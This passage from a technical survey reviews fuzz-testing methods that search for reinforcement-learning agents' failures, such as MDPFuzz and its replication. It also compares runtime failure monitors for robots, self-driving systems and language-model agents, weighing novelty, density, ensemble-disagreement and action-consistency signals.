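If agents fail mostly in unfamiliar states, steering tests toward those states should find more failures than random testing with the same effort. Several fuzz testing programs work this way, so their results offer a practical test of whether unfamiliarity is a useful warning signal. The test is indirect because most of these programs measure novelty relative to the tests they have already run, not the agent's training. They also measure it using the states of the environment rather than the agent's activations.

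In the five-state table, 30.5% of runs would fail in a search confined to the rare states C and D, compared with 31% if runs were spread evenly over all five states. The confined search would find the failures in D but none of those in E.

### How MDPFuzz looks for new behaviour

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) introduced the best-known of these programs. MDPFuzz needs only the states an agent passes through and the total reward of each run. It fills a pool with random starting states, then repeatedly picks one, changes it slightly and runs the agent from there. It never alters later states, because that could produce a run that is impossible in reality.

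MDPFuzz draws some starts more often than others, in proportion to their sensitivity:

$$e(s_0) = \frac{|R(s_0) - R(s_0 + \Delta)|}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

where $\Delta$ is a small random change and $R$ is the total reward of the run. If a tiny change of start makes a large difference to the reward, further changes are likely to produce varied results.

To judge whether a run is new, MDPFuzz estimates how common its sequence of states is among earlier runs. Comparing it with each earlier run would take about 54 seconds once there are 1,000 of them. Pang and colleagues reduced this to 0.25 seconds by assuming that each state depends only on the one before it. They then need just two Gaussian mixtures, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states:

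$$p(s_0,\dots,s_{M-1}) = p(s_0)\prod_{i=1}^{M-1}\frac{p(s_{i-1},\,s_i)}{p(s_{i-1})}.$$

Each fraction is the density of a state given the previous one. If a changed start doesn't lead to a crash, MDPFuzz adds it to the pool when its run earns less reward than the original start's run or has a density below a threshold, usually 0.01. After a low-density run, MDPFuzz also updates the mixtures so that similar runs no longer count as new.

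Pang and colleagues used MDPFuzz to test five systems, including driving agents in the CARLA simulator and a neural network version of ACAS Xu, which prevents collisions between aircraft. In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found more crashes with density guidance, which steers tests toward unfamiliar states, than without it. On ACAS Xu, the version without guidance found almost nothing new after the first four hours, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight.

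They also reported that activations in crashing runs differed from those in normal runs, although the starting situations looked ordinary. A detector based on clusters of activations had an AUROC above 0.78 for every system. This is weaker support for latent density than it seems, because half of the 6,000 activations came from crashes MDPFuzz had already found. They also split the data at random, which may have put neighbouring steps of the same crash in both the training and test sets.

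### The replication

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) reports serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In a game where several agents must spread out without colliding, the pool stored the final states of runs instead of their starting states, so many later tests started from a game that was already won or lost. For a two-legged robot walking over rough ground, about 20% of the attempts to change the starting state left it unchanged. The code included a version without density for only one task, and that version still calculated densities it didn't use, which put it at a disadvantage in a timed comparison.

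Mazouni and colleagues repaired the code and repeated the timed runs. The version without density found more failures in three of the four tasks, all but CARLA. When they left the bugs in the collision game, the version with density found more failures there, as in the original study. The bugs therefore probably affected the published result.

They then rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each one 5,000 tests per task, so that speed no longer mattered. They also added a random tester and three new tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and driving a taxi. Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks and tied with it on the spacecraft. The version without density found at least as many failures as the full version in every task, with 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. Calculating densities more than doubled the total running time in every task except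 CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow.

Badly chosen settings don't seem to explain this. Mazouni and colleagues tried three thresholds from 0.01 to 1, and 20 combinations of the number of Gaussians and the mixtures' update rate. None justified using density.

The threshold made little difference because most densities were either close to zero or enormous, as one would expect from a long product. The product of 100 fractions is about 0.00003 if each is 0.9 and about 14,000 if each is 1.1. The fractions also depend on the units of measurement, so giving a position in centimetres instead of metres divides each of them by 100. A fixed threshold of 0.01 therefore separates familiar runs from unfamiliar ones poorly, and the replication is stronger evidence against this measure than against using unfamiliarity to steer tests.

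A smaller comparison also found no benefit from density. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each method 50 tests on a simulated parking task and repeated this ten times. MDPFuzz found an average of 0.5 new failures with density and 0.7 without it, and random testing found 0.5. However, 50 tests are very few for a method that has to build up a pool.

### Novelty when rewards are no help

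Without density, MDPFuzz can still guide its search by keeping changed starts that earn less reward. Reward gives little guidance in Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, because every successful run earns the same amount. A changed start earns less only if it fails, so one that passes can enter the pool only because of low density.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares how many tests different methods need to find a first failure on tasks including this one. The well-trained agents failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests. CureFuzz, one of the other methods, measures a situation's novelty, or "curiosity", by training one network to imitate another on the situations tested so far. The imitation is worse in situations unlike the ones already tested. The study's own method, prior random testing, places each test far from earlier ones and begins with the situations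 that a person would expect to be hardest.

| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Prior random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 616 | 614 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,268 (without density) | 1,117 | 525 |

On Cart Pole, both novelty-seeking fuzzers needed more than four times as many tests as random testing. Novelty may not be the only reason, because both fuzzers began with 2,000 starts that the agent had passed and changed them only slightly, which kept the tests close to situations it could handle. The table excludes the tests needed to prepare those starts.

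MDPFuzz did extremely well on Mountain Car, but there the failures are surrounded by starting states with low rewards, so searching toward lower rewards leads directly to them. On the humanoid, calculating the density took about 553 seconds per test. Preparing the 2,000 starting states would have taken more than 12 days, so the researchers switched density guidance off.

Prior random testing beat random testing in all four tasks. It also favours novelty by spreading its tests evenly over the possible starting conditions. But the researchers attribute its success mainly to failures being where a person would expect them, such as Cart Pole starts with the cart far from the centre and moving fast. The method was less efficient on Mountain Car because they had expected failures in the middle of the range, and the failures were slightly to one side.

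### Does the 2026 comparison contradict the replication?

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found MDPFuzz to be the best of five fuzzers at finding crashes. They ran each fuzzer and a random tester for 12 hours on Mountain Car, BipedalWalker (the two-legged robot) and CARLA, and repeated this five times. To exclude impossible situations, they counted a crash only if another well-trained agent completed the same task from the same start. These are the averages for BipedalWalker:

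| Method | What it favours | Tests | Distinct crashes | Crashes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Nothing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81 |
| MDPFuzz | Low reward and high sensitivity, perhaps also low density | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32 |
| QDFuzz | Poor runs of many different kinds | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56 |
| G-Model | Generated starts that lead to unusual final states | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.04 |
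| CureFuzz | Situations that its network predicts badly | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.14 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Unfamiliar sequences of states | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32 |

MDPFuzz found 48.82% more crashes than random testing while running 19% fewer tests. Each of its tests was 1.8 times as likely to produce a crash, so its lead must come from how it chooses tests, although Kang and colleagues credit the lead largely to speed. Speed does explain why MDPFuzz found more crashes than QDFuzz, whose tests produced crashes more often.

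It is unclear whether density played any part in those choices. Kang and colleagues write that they adopted an "updated version" of MDPFuzz because the replication had found that simpler search rules often work better, but they don't say whether density guidance was on. The replication's software can run with or without it, according to its PyPI download page, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*.

The number of tests suggests that the density calculation was switched off. MDPFuzz completed a BipedalWalker test every 0.12 seconds on average, while Pang and colleagues needed 0.25 seconds just to calculate the density of a run with 100 states, and BipedalWalker runs can last 300 steps. In the replication, calculating density more than doubled the running time on this task, yet here MDPFuzz completed 81% as many tests as the random tester. These figures are not proof, because faster hardware or parallel computation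 could account for some of this.

If density was off, both studies found that a fuzzer guided by reward and sensitivity beats random testing on BipedalWalker. Even if it was on, their results don't conflict on whether density helps, because Kang and colleagues never compared MDPFuzz with and without it.

The results for CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz are better evidence on whether novelty helps. SeqDivFuzz compares each run with earlier ones while it is in progress and stops it if it looks too similar. The two methods found more crashes than random testing only on the simplest task, Mountain Car, where each found 1.21 per 100 tests, compared with 0.91 for random testing. Both found fewer than random testing on BipedalWalker. In CARLA, CureFuzz found 6.33 and SeqDivFuzz 3.81, compared with 6.61 for random testing, though these figures varied greatly between runs.

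The total number of crashes makes these methods look worse than they are. SeqDivFuzz ran 7,413 tests on BipedalWalker, which at random testing's crash rate would have produced about 134 crashes, compared with random testing's total of 8,026. Most of its shortfall comes from running so few tests, because its comparisons are slow and it discarded so many starts that it ran out before the 12 hours were over. CureFuzz found 1,000 crashes in every run on BipedalWalker, the same as the number of starts it was given, so its rules for discarding starts may have capped the total. It may also be at a disadvantage because its published code, soarsmu's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*, builds on the original MDPFuzz code, though Kang and colleagues say they used corrected implementations where these existed.

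### Fewer crashes, but more varied ones

A team repairing an agent may prefer a few different crashes to thousands of similar ones. Kang and colleagues measured variety by clustering the starting conditions that led to crashes and, separately, the runs themselves.

On BipedalWalker, the starting conditions that SeqDivFuzz found formed 8 clusters on average, compared with 2 for every other method. But its crashing runs formed only 2 clusters, compared with about 16 for random testing and 13 for MDPFuzz. With SeqDivFuzz, the robot fell in much the same way from very different starts. (In one passage, Kang and colleagues mistakenly present the 8 clusters as a measure of varied behaviour.) In CARLA, SeqDivFuzz did well on both measures, with 10 clusters of starting conditions and 8.4 clusters of runs, compared with 2 and 6.2 for random testing. MDPFuzz found the most crashes there, but its runs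 formed only 2 clusters.

SeqDivFuzz's crashes were also useful for repairing the agent. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on crashes from one method at a time, then ran all six methods again. Only SeqDivFuzz's crashes led every method to find fewer crashes than before, with drops of 2% to 80%. Novelty alone doesn't explain the benefit, because random testing found 48% more crashes after the agent was retrained on CureFuzz's.

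The methods rarely found crashes from the same starts, so running several would find more crashes than running one. For the same reason, a signal could predict one fuzzer's crashes well and another's poorly.

### Predictors that learn from past failures

Another way to steer tests is to learn from the agent's past failures. The predictor that Uesato and colleagues trained on failures from early training also worked for a driving agent, where it reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a crash from 1,000 to 5. For the humanoid, rerunning the starting conditions that had led to failure during training took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 33 for the predictor, so the predictor had generalized beyond the failures it was trained on.

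They use a simplified case to explain why weaker agents can be informative. Suppose the failure rate is the product of the difficulty $g$ of the start $x$ and the weakness $h$ of the agent $\theta$:

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta).$$

An agent that fails 100 times as often then provides 100 times as many examples for learning $g$. The predictor can be badly wrong about $h$ and still be useful, because $h$ doesn't affect which starts rank as most dangerous.

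Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, added a search to this idea. Their program, Indago, trains a classifier on the starts and outcomes recorded during training. It then changes the features of a start that most affect the predicted chance of failure, and runs the agent only on the starts with the highest predicted chance. Across parking, humanoid and driving tasks, Indago found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and the failures were more varied.

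STARLA, a related method by Zolfagharian and colleagues, turns the agent's $Q$ values along an episode into a sequence of zeros and ones and trains a set of decision trees to predict failure from that sequence. These value estimates can be useful even when they are wrong, since the trees can learn which patterns precede failures. But the trees can learn only from the kinds of failure in their training data.

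Old failures can also be misleading. When Xu and colleagues reran recorded starts with the finished agents, about three in five of the starts that had failed on the parking and humanoid tasks now passed. Some starts that had passed now failed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but they fit Corsi and colleagues' finding that unsafe regions move during training. Indago's classifier had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 on the three tasks when measured against the new outcomes. For parking spaces absent from its training data, it scored 0.43, worse than guessing.

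Xu and colleagues' own method, DreamTest, trains a world model on the complete training log, including observations and actions. The model simulates several episodes from a proposed start and predicts at each step whether the episode ends there and whether it ends in failure. DreamTest's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.83 on the same three tasks and 0.63 on the new parking spaces.

The parking experiment directly compares learning from failures with looking for novelty, using 50 tests per method. The researchers counted only failures missing from the training log, because earlier studies had also counted repeats of known failures. Ten DreamTest models, used only to rank randomly generated starts, found 6.6 new failures on average, and ten Indago classifiers found 2.7. Random testing and MDPFuzz with density each found 0.5. When DreamTest instead searched outward from known failures, it found 14.5.

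Adding variety as a second goal made little difference to the number of failures found. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extended Indago to look for starts that are both likely to fail and different from one another. In the parking experiment, this version found 5.7 new failures, compared with 4.8 or 5.4 for a single Indago classifier, depending on the search method.

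All these predictors need recorded failures as labels, so none is strictly attack-free. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that STARLA and Indago depend on such labels but doesn't test either one, so its results don't show whether a person's guess about which situations are hard can work as well as a predictor trained on failures.

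## Do the signals warn of failures on robots and under changed operating conditions?

A fuzzer uses a signal to decide where to test an agent, while a monitor uses one during operation to decide whether to stop the agent, call a person or hand control to a simpler system. Most direct comparisons between signals come from research on monitors, because a single set of recorded failures can be used to score every signal.

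### Choosing when to hand over control

In 2020, Rotman and colleagues made what they believed was the first such comparison for agents that make sequences of decisions. They tested Pensieve, which streams video in segments of about four seconds and chooses one of six picture qualities for each. It earns reward for high quality and loses reward for interruptions and changes in quality. Pensieve beats a simple rule called Buffer-Based on networks like those it trained on, but on other networks it usually does worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing at random. The monitor therefore handed control to Buffer-Based when a signal crossed its threshold.

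Three signals were tested. The first was novelty detection, which used a one-class support vector machine to learn a boundary around most of the training data and check whether recent network speeds fell outside it. The second was disagreement among five agents, and the third was disagreement among five value functions trained for one agent. For both disagreement signals, the two outputs furthest from the average were discarded before the spread was measured.

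The experiment ran on an emulated network that replayed mobile connections recorded in Norway and Belgium or used speeds drawn from four artificial distributions. Training on each of these six data sets and testing on the other five gave 30 mismatched pairs.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the thresholds so that all three monitored systems earned the same reward on familiar networks. This reward was higher than Buffer-Based's but lower than that of Pensieve without a monitor. False alarms caused the shortfall, since each needless handover on a familiar network loses some of Pensieve's advantage.

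On unfamiliar networks, all three monitors improved on Pensieve's average, median and worst results. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case, while value disagreement had the best single result. Disagreement among agents came last, with an average below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect this is because equally good agents can differ in harmless ways, so a threshold high enough to keep false alarms down misses real trouble. Novelty detection also trained in under eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value function and eight hours for each agent.

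The ranking is weaker evidence about failure prediction than it looks, because it measures reward after a handover to the fallback, and the fallback was better on most of the unfamiliar networks. A monitor that switched whenever anything looked new would do well in such a test. The test included few cases like state C in the five-state table, where the situation is unfamiliar but the agent copes.

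### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Many robot monitors now set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the rate of false alarms using only successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use it in a monitor called FAIL-Detect. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record successful runs, calculate the signal $s_t$ at every time step $t$, and split the runs into groups A and B.
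2. Use group A to calculate the signal's average $\mu_t$ at each step and a width $w_t$ that reflects how much it normally varies there.
3. For each run $j$ in group B, find the largest amount by which the signal exceeded the average, measured in units of that width:
$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{w_t}.$$
4. Choose $h$ so that all but a small share $\alpha$ of these values lie at or below it. With 99 runs and $\alpha$ = 5%, $h$ is the 95th smallest value.
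5. In operation, raise an alarm as soon as $s_t > \mu_t + h\,w_t$.

If a new run succeeds under the same conditions, its largest excess is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 recorded ones, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding $h$. For any signal, this limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, not just at each step.

That last property is also a weakness, because a signal made of random numbers would get the same guarantee and would detect only about 5% of failures. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, and it requires enough data. With $n$ runs in group B, even a threshold at the highest recorded value leaves a false-alarm chance of up to $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% limit requires at least 19 runs. In FAIL-Detect's laboratory tests, group B had between 12 and 23 runs, and with 12 the lowest possible limit is 7.7%.

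### What signals learned from success can detect

The robots in these tests learned by imitating human demonstrations, without rewards, so they have no value estimates. Results from monitors like FAIL-Detect therefore can't show whether a low value estimate would have warned of a failure.

FAIL-Detect's most successful signal, logpZO, comes from a density model of the robot's observations, which combine image features with the robot's own position. Training pairs each observation $O$ with random noise $Z$ from a standard normal distribution. It then teaches a network $f$ the direction from one to the other at every point along the straight line between them:

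$$f\big(O + u(Z - O),\, u\big) \approx Z - O, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

For a new observation, the monitor takes one step along the predicted direction and measures how far from the centre it lands:

$$\hat Z = O + f(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert \hat Z\rVert^2.$$

Familiar observations should land where ordinary noise would, and unfamiliar ones should land further out. This score leaves out the correction for stretching that is part of the full density formula for a normalizing flow. That correction is hard to estimate when observations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

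Xu and colleagues compared nine signals on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg. They ran each task both normally and with the camera raised 10 cm partway through. They scored the signals on two measures of accuracy, which gave 16 comparisons in all. The density score came first in 9 or 10 of them (the paper gives both figures). A signal based on the consistency of successive action plans came first in 4. Random network distillation, which measures novelty by imitation, as CureFuzz does, came first in 2. The distance to the nearest of 64 clusters of observations never came first.

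In laboratory tests where a two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, the density score came first in 7 of 12 comparisons. The best signal in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% in the laboratory. A team has to choose its signal before seeing the results, so it should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

Changed conditions hurt the signals more on the real robot than in simulation. In simulation, thresholds set on ordinary runs still worked after the camera moved. But when the real robot faced a crumpled towel beside a blue spatula, or a green towel instead of a white or grey one, most signals did worse with thresholds from ordinary runs, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but a team can't do this before it has encountered that setting. Xu and colleagues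 argue that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures. They may be right, but redefining failure after seeing the alarms makes the test much easier to pass.

### Requiring two warnings at once

One way to avoid such false alarms is to require a second sign of trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also scattered. FIPER measures unfamiliarity by random network distillation on the policy's internal representation of its observations.

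To measure scatter, FIPER samples many action sequences from the policy for the same observation, sorts the sampled values into bins, and calculates their entropy, $-\sum_b p_b \log p_b$, where $p_b$ is the share of samples in bin $b$. Variance would be misleading here because it can be high when the policy has only two clear plans. Suppose half the samples steer past an obstacle at −1 and half at +1. The variance is 1 and the entropy is 0.69. If the samples are instead spread evenly over ten bins between −1 and +1, the variance drops to about a third but the entropy rises to 2.3.

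The tests covered three tasks in simulation and two in the laboratory, which were folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The table compares FIPER's rule with a rule that needs only one of the two warnings, under each of three ways of setting the thresholds.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings | Separate limit for each step | 91% | 35% |
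| Both warnings | Conformal band, as in FAIL-Detect | 72% | 16% |
| Both warnings | One conformal limit for all steps | 59% | 13% |
| Either warning | Separate limit for each step | 100% | 95% |
| Either warning | Conformal band | 98% | 82% |
| Either warning | One conformal limit for all steps | 93% | 57% |

With the "or" rule, the monitor detects almost every failure but also flags most successes. The "and" rule is much more selective, but it still flags 35% of successful runs while detecting 91% of failures. If one run in ten fails, only 22% of its alarms are correct. The conformal guarantee does not cover the separate limits, because they control false alarms at each step and not over a whole run.

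Even the conformal band produced more false alarms than its guarantee would suggest. Averaged over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%, the monitor flagged 16% of successful runs, compared with an average limit of 5.5%. The most likely reason is that many successful runs took place under changed conditions. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs for training and calibration, which the guarantee does not strictly allow.

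Most of the accuracy came from the scatter of actions, which had an average balanced accuracy of 0.74 when used alone, compared with 0.67 for unfamiliarity and 0.78 for the two together. On the same tasks, FAIL-Detect's density score reached 0.69 and cluster distance 0.61. These figures are probably too high as measures of advance warning, because Li and colleagues found that FIPER was at or only slightly above chance a quarter of the way through a run.

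The scatter of one policy's proposals also differs from disagreement among separately trained networks. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Römer and colleagues tested such ensembles, which Xu and colleagues left out because of the computation they require.

### Failures without hesitation

A rule that flags failures only when a robot's actions are scattered will miss a robot that confidently makes a mistake. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built a monitor, Sentinel, to handle erratic and confident failures separately.

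To detect erratic failures, Sentinel uses the consistency signal that FAIL-Detect and FIPER later included in their comparisons. The robot plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few, and then plans again. The two plans overlap in time, so the monitor can compare what they propose for the same moments. If $\bar\pi_i$ is the earlier plan's distribution of actions for the overlap and $\tilde\pi_{i+1}$ the later plan's, the signal after $j$ rounds of replanning is

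$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(\bar\pi_i, \tilde\pi_{i+1}),$$

where $D$ measures how different the two distributions are. A robot that plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again builds up a high total.

In a simulation where two robots close a box, this signal detected 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 6% of successes. It detected only 44% of failures in simulated tests where most failures were due to lack of progress. A robot can stall, or repeatedly plan to put an object in the wrong place, while its successive plans agree perfectly. As with an ensemble, comparing the plans cannot reveal an error they share, so a confident mistake of this kind looks like state E.

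Sentinel therefore adds a separate vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video. The model is given a description of the task, the time elapsed and a video of the run so far, and is used to assess whether the robot is making progress. With both parts running, Sentinel detected 93% of failures in the tests dominated by lack of progress, but its false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something.

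Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel in the laboratory on 20 runs in which a robot pushed a chair. The consistency signal caught 8 of the 10 failures, and the vision-language model caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm. But 10 failures is a small sample, and a monitor that catches three in four failures on average would have about a 6% chance of catching all 10.

The box-closing test also shows that a monitor can raise false alarms when it treats unfamiliarity as failure. When the researchers changed the size of the box, the robots succeeded in 41% of runs, but signals based on the similarity of image features flagged every run, including the successful ones. Feature similarity worked well in another simulated task, PushT, because failing runs there happened to look different from successful ones.

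### Robots that take on new tasks

Unfamiliar situations are routine for vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. *SAFE* (2025) compares failure signals for three such models in simulation, on tasks whose runs the detectors had already seen and on new tasks. The study's own detector is a small network that learns to predict failure from the robot model's internal features, using both successful and failed runs. These are some of the average AUROCs:

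| Signal | Tasks already seen | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE's trained detector | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Distance to the most similar recorded features | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| FAIL-Detect's density score | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Distance to clusters | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Variance of ten proposed actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Signals based on internal features score 3 to 13 points lower on new tasks, while the score for action variance hardly changes. In one set of simulated tasks, the score for Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.88 to 0.53. Features far from the recorded ones may simply belong to another task.

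The distance and density scores in this comparison use failed runs as well as successful ones, so they are not attack-free. They measure how far a state is from the features of successful runs and subtract its distance from those of failed runs. A team without recorded failures might therefore get worse results from them.

*SAFE* includes a t-SNE map on which failures from different tasks cluster in one "failure zone". Bergam and colleagues showed that t-SNE can exaggerate such separation, so the AUROC on new tasks is better evidence that the failures have something in common. But the detector in the table adds up its outputs over time, so its score can only rise. If failing runs last longer, part of the detector's advantage comes from their length.

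The study also used a laboratory robot on 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs per task. The trained detector again did best, followed closely by a distance measure.

Several methods from 2026 are designed to work without failed runs or multiple models. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the Mahalanobis distance in the last layer with a check on whether overlapping action plans agree, and reports good results in simulation and on real robots. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to one model's weights and measures how far the actions diverge. This takes less compute than training an ensemble, but the variants probably share more errors than separately trained models do.

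A monitor's warning can come very shortly before a failure. *LM-X* (2026) raises an alarm when uncertainty about the robot's actions suddenly increases. On seven tasks with real robots, with the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before the failure, or 0.93 seconds for a version without large-scale pretraining. That may be enough time for an automatic stop but hardly enough for a person to take over. *ReAP* (2026) aims to warn earlier by predicting how the robot's planned actions will change a learned representation of its situation and estimating the risk from that prediction.

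### Predicting the mistakes of driving systems

Disagreement among separately trained networks has had its clearest success in simulated driving. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) used recordings of 265 failures, mostly cars leaving the road. Some happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, and others in sunshine because the driving network was faulty. The network steers the car from camera images, and the ensemble signal is the spread of the steering angles that several such networks output.

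They compared this with three other signals. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. SelfOracle trains a second network to reconstruct ordinary camera images and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. ThirdEye uses maps of the image areas that most influence the driving network. The first two columns of figures are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

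| Signal | Failures detected | Alarms that were right | Failures detected three seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 84% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 83% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 82% |

Five networks needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image, so the computation would not rule them out for a real car.

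Grewal and colleagues trained new networks to score images recorded while other networks drove the car, so these results do not show that an agent's own uncertainty predicts its failures. A car drifting off its line produces unusual images, and the outputs of sound networks may differ on those images even if the faulty network driving the car shows no uncertainty. The ensemble therefore gives a safety monitor a useful outside comparison, but the results are weaker evidence that uncertainty can locate the driving network's weak points in advance.

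The way false alarms were counted may also make the signals look better than they are. According to the method description, false alarms came from ordinary sunny runs, although another passage refers to anomalous conditions. If they were counted only on sunny runs, a signal that merely detected snow would look excellent, even if it stopped every car that was coping with the snow.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) used recordings of real traffic to examine VAD, a system that plans a car's path from camera images. The study counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. The planner never controlled the car, so nobody knows whether it would have corrected itself.

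Latent density was almost useless here. Gaussian mixtures fitted to the planner's image features and to its internal overhead view of the scene had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53. A network trained on examples of failure reached 0.84 using the planner's internal features. But the same kind of network reached 0.90 using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. Adding the internal features to these inputs gave 0.89.

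The planned path is part of the definition of failure, which may make the task easier for a predictor that receives it. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test for planned paths that touched the edge of the road, without giving the predictor a map. The outputs still did better than the internal features, at 0.82 compared with 0.78.

Latent density had some value for a second system, which maps nearby lanes. It predicted large errors in the lanes' shape with an AUROC of up to 0.73, compared with 0.78 for a trained predictor with access to internal features and 0.83 for one that used only the system's output. Density therefore tracks errors in some systems and not in others, and a team can't tell whether it works for their system without checking it against that system's failures.

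Evidence from real operation is scarce. The comparisons on robots and cars ran in simulators, in laboratories or on recordings. Advani and colleagues mention work by Kuhn and colleagues from 2020 and 2021 that predicted disengagements, when an automated car's driving system gives up control or a person takes over. The predictors used either the vehicle's state and the number of objects it had detected, or the sequence of paths it had planned. This work treated the driving system as a black box, so it didn't test whether the system's latent density, value estimates, ensemble disagreement or clusters would have warned of the disengagements. Disengagements also don't always indicate failure, because a cautious driver may take over when the system would have acted correctly.

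### From a warning to a map

A monitor and a map of brittle regions answer different questions. At step $t$, a monitor estimates the chance that the current run will fail, given everything observed so far:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid o_0, o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

A map made before release estimates the failure rate $f(x)$ for situations $x$ that the agent may not have met, whereas a monitor can use symptoms that appear only after a mistake. FAIL-Detect's density score jumps when the gripper loses hold of the square nut, and *SAFE*'s detector responded on the laboratory robot after an object slipped or the robot froze. Those alarms are correct, but the brittle region is the earlier situation in which the robot chose a poor grip. The error that revealed Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor was also available only after the robot had acted.

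Alarms can still suggest where to look for failures. An engineer could trace a flagged run back to the first step at which the signal rose, then restart the agent many times from that state and from unflagged states at the same step. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted simulated robots from saved states, though for a different purpose. If the agent fails more often from the flagged states, the signal has located a risky region. If it fails equally often from both, the signal may have responded to something harmless. If it fails every time from the flagged states, the signal probably rose after the decisive mistake, and the engineer needs to restart from earlier steps. This check mostly requires a simulator, because a physical robot can rarely return to exactly the same state.

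*EvoEye* (2026) monitors signals from several modules of a driving system to warn of failures, then selects further scenarios to test in a simulator and uses the outcomes to improve its predictions. If a team also recorded the failure rate in each scenario, the same runs would begin to map where the system is likely to fail. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* traces a robot's failures to the training demonstrations that most influenced them. This could help explain why a region is brittle once someone has found it.

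When a monitor gives no warning, the result is much harder to use. The agent may be safe, it may never have entered the dangerous region, or it may have failed with complete confidence. Before marking a region as safe, the engineer would have to run the agent there and check whether it fails.

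## Do the signals carry over to agents built on language models?

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of text, called a token, from the text so far. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model writes a message or a call to a tool, such as a web search or a database query. The program adds the result to the text, and the model continues. The model has activations like any other network (researchers usually call them hidden states), but it usually has no value estimate. Its actions are text, so two differently worded messages can amount to the same action.

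Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* why signals developed for answering single questions are harder to use with agents. Many providers of leading models don't consistently release token probabilities, and repeating a long task many times is expensive. The text also grows and accumulates noisy tool results, which makes the model's stated confidence less reliable. They tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, and averaged each signal over the whole run. Token probability, token entropy and stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69.

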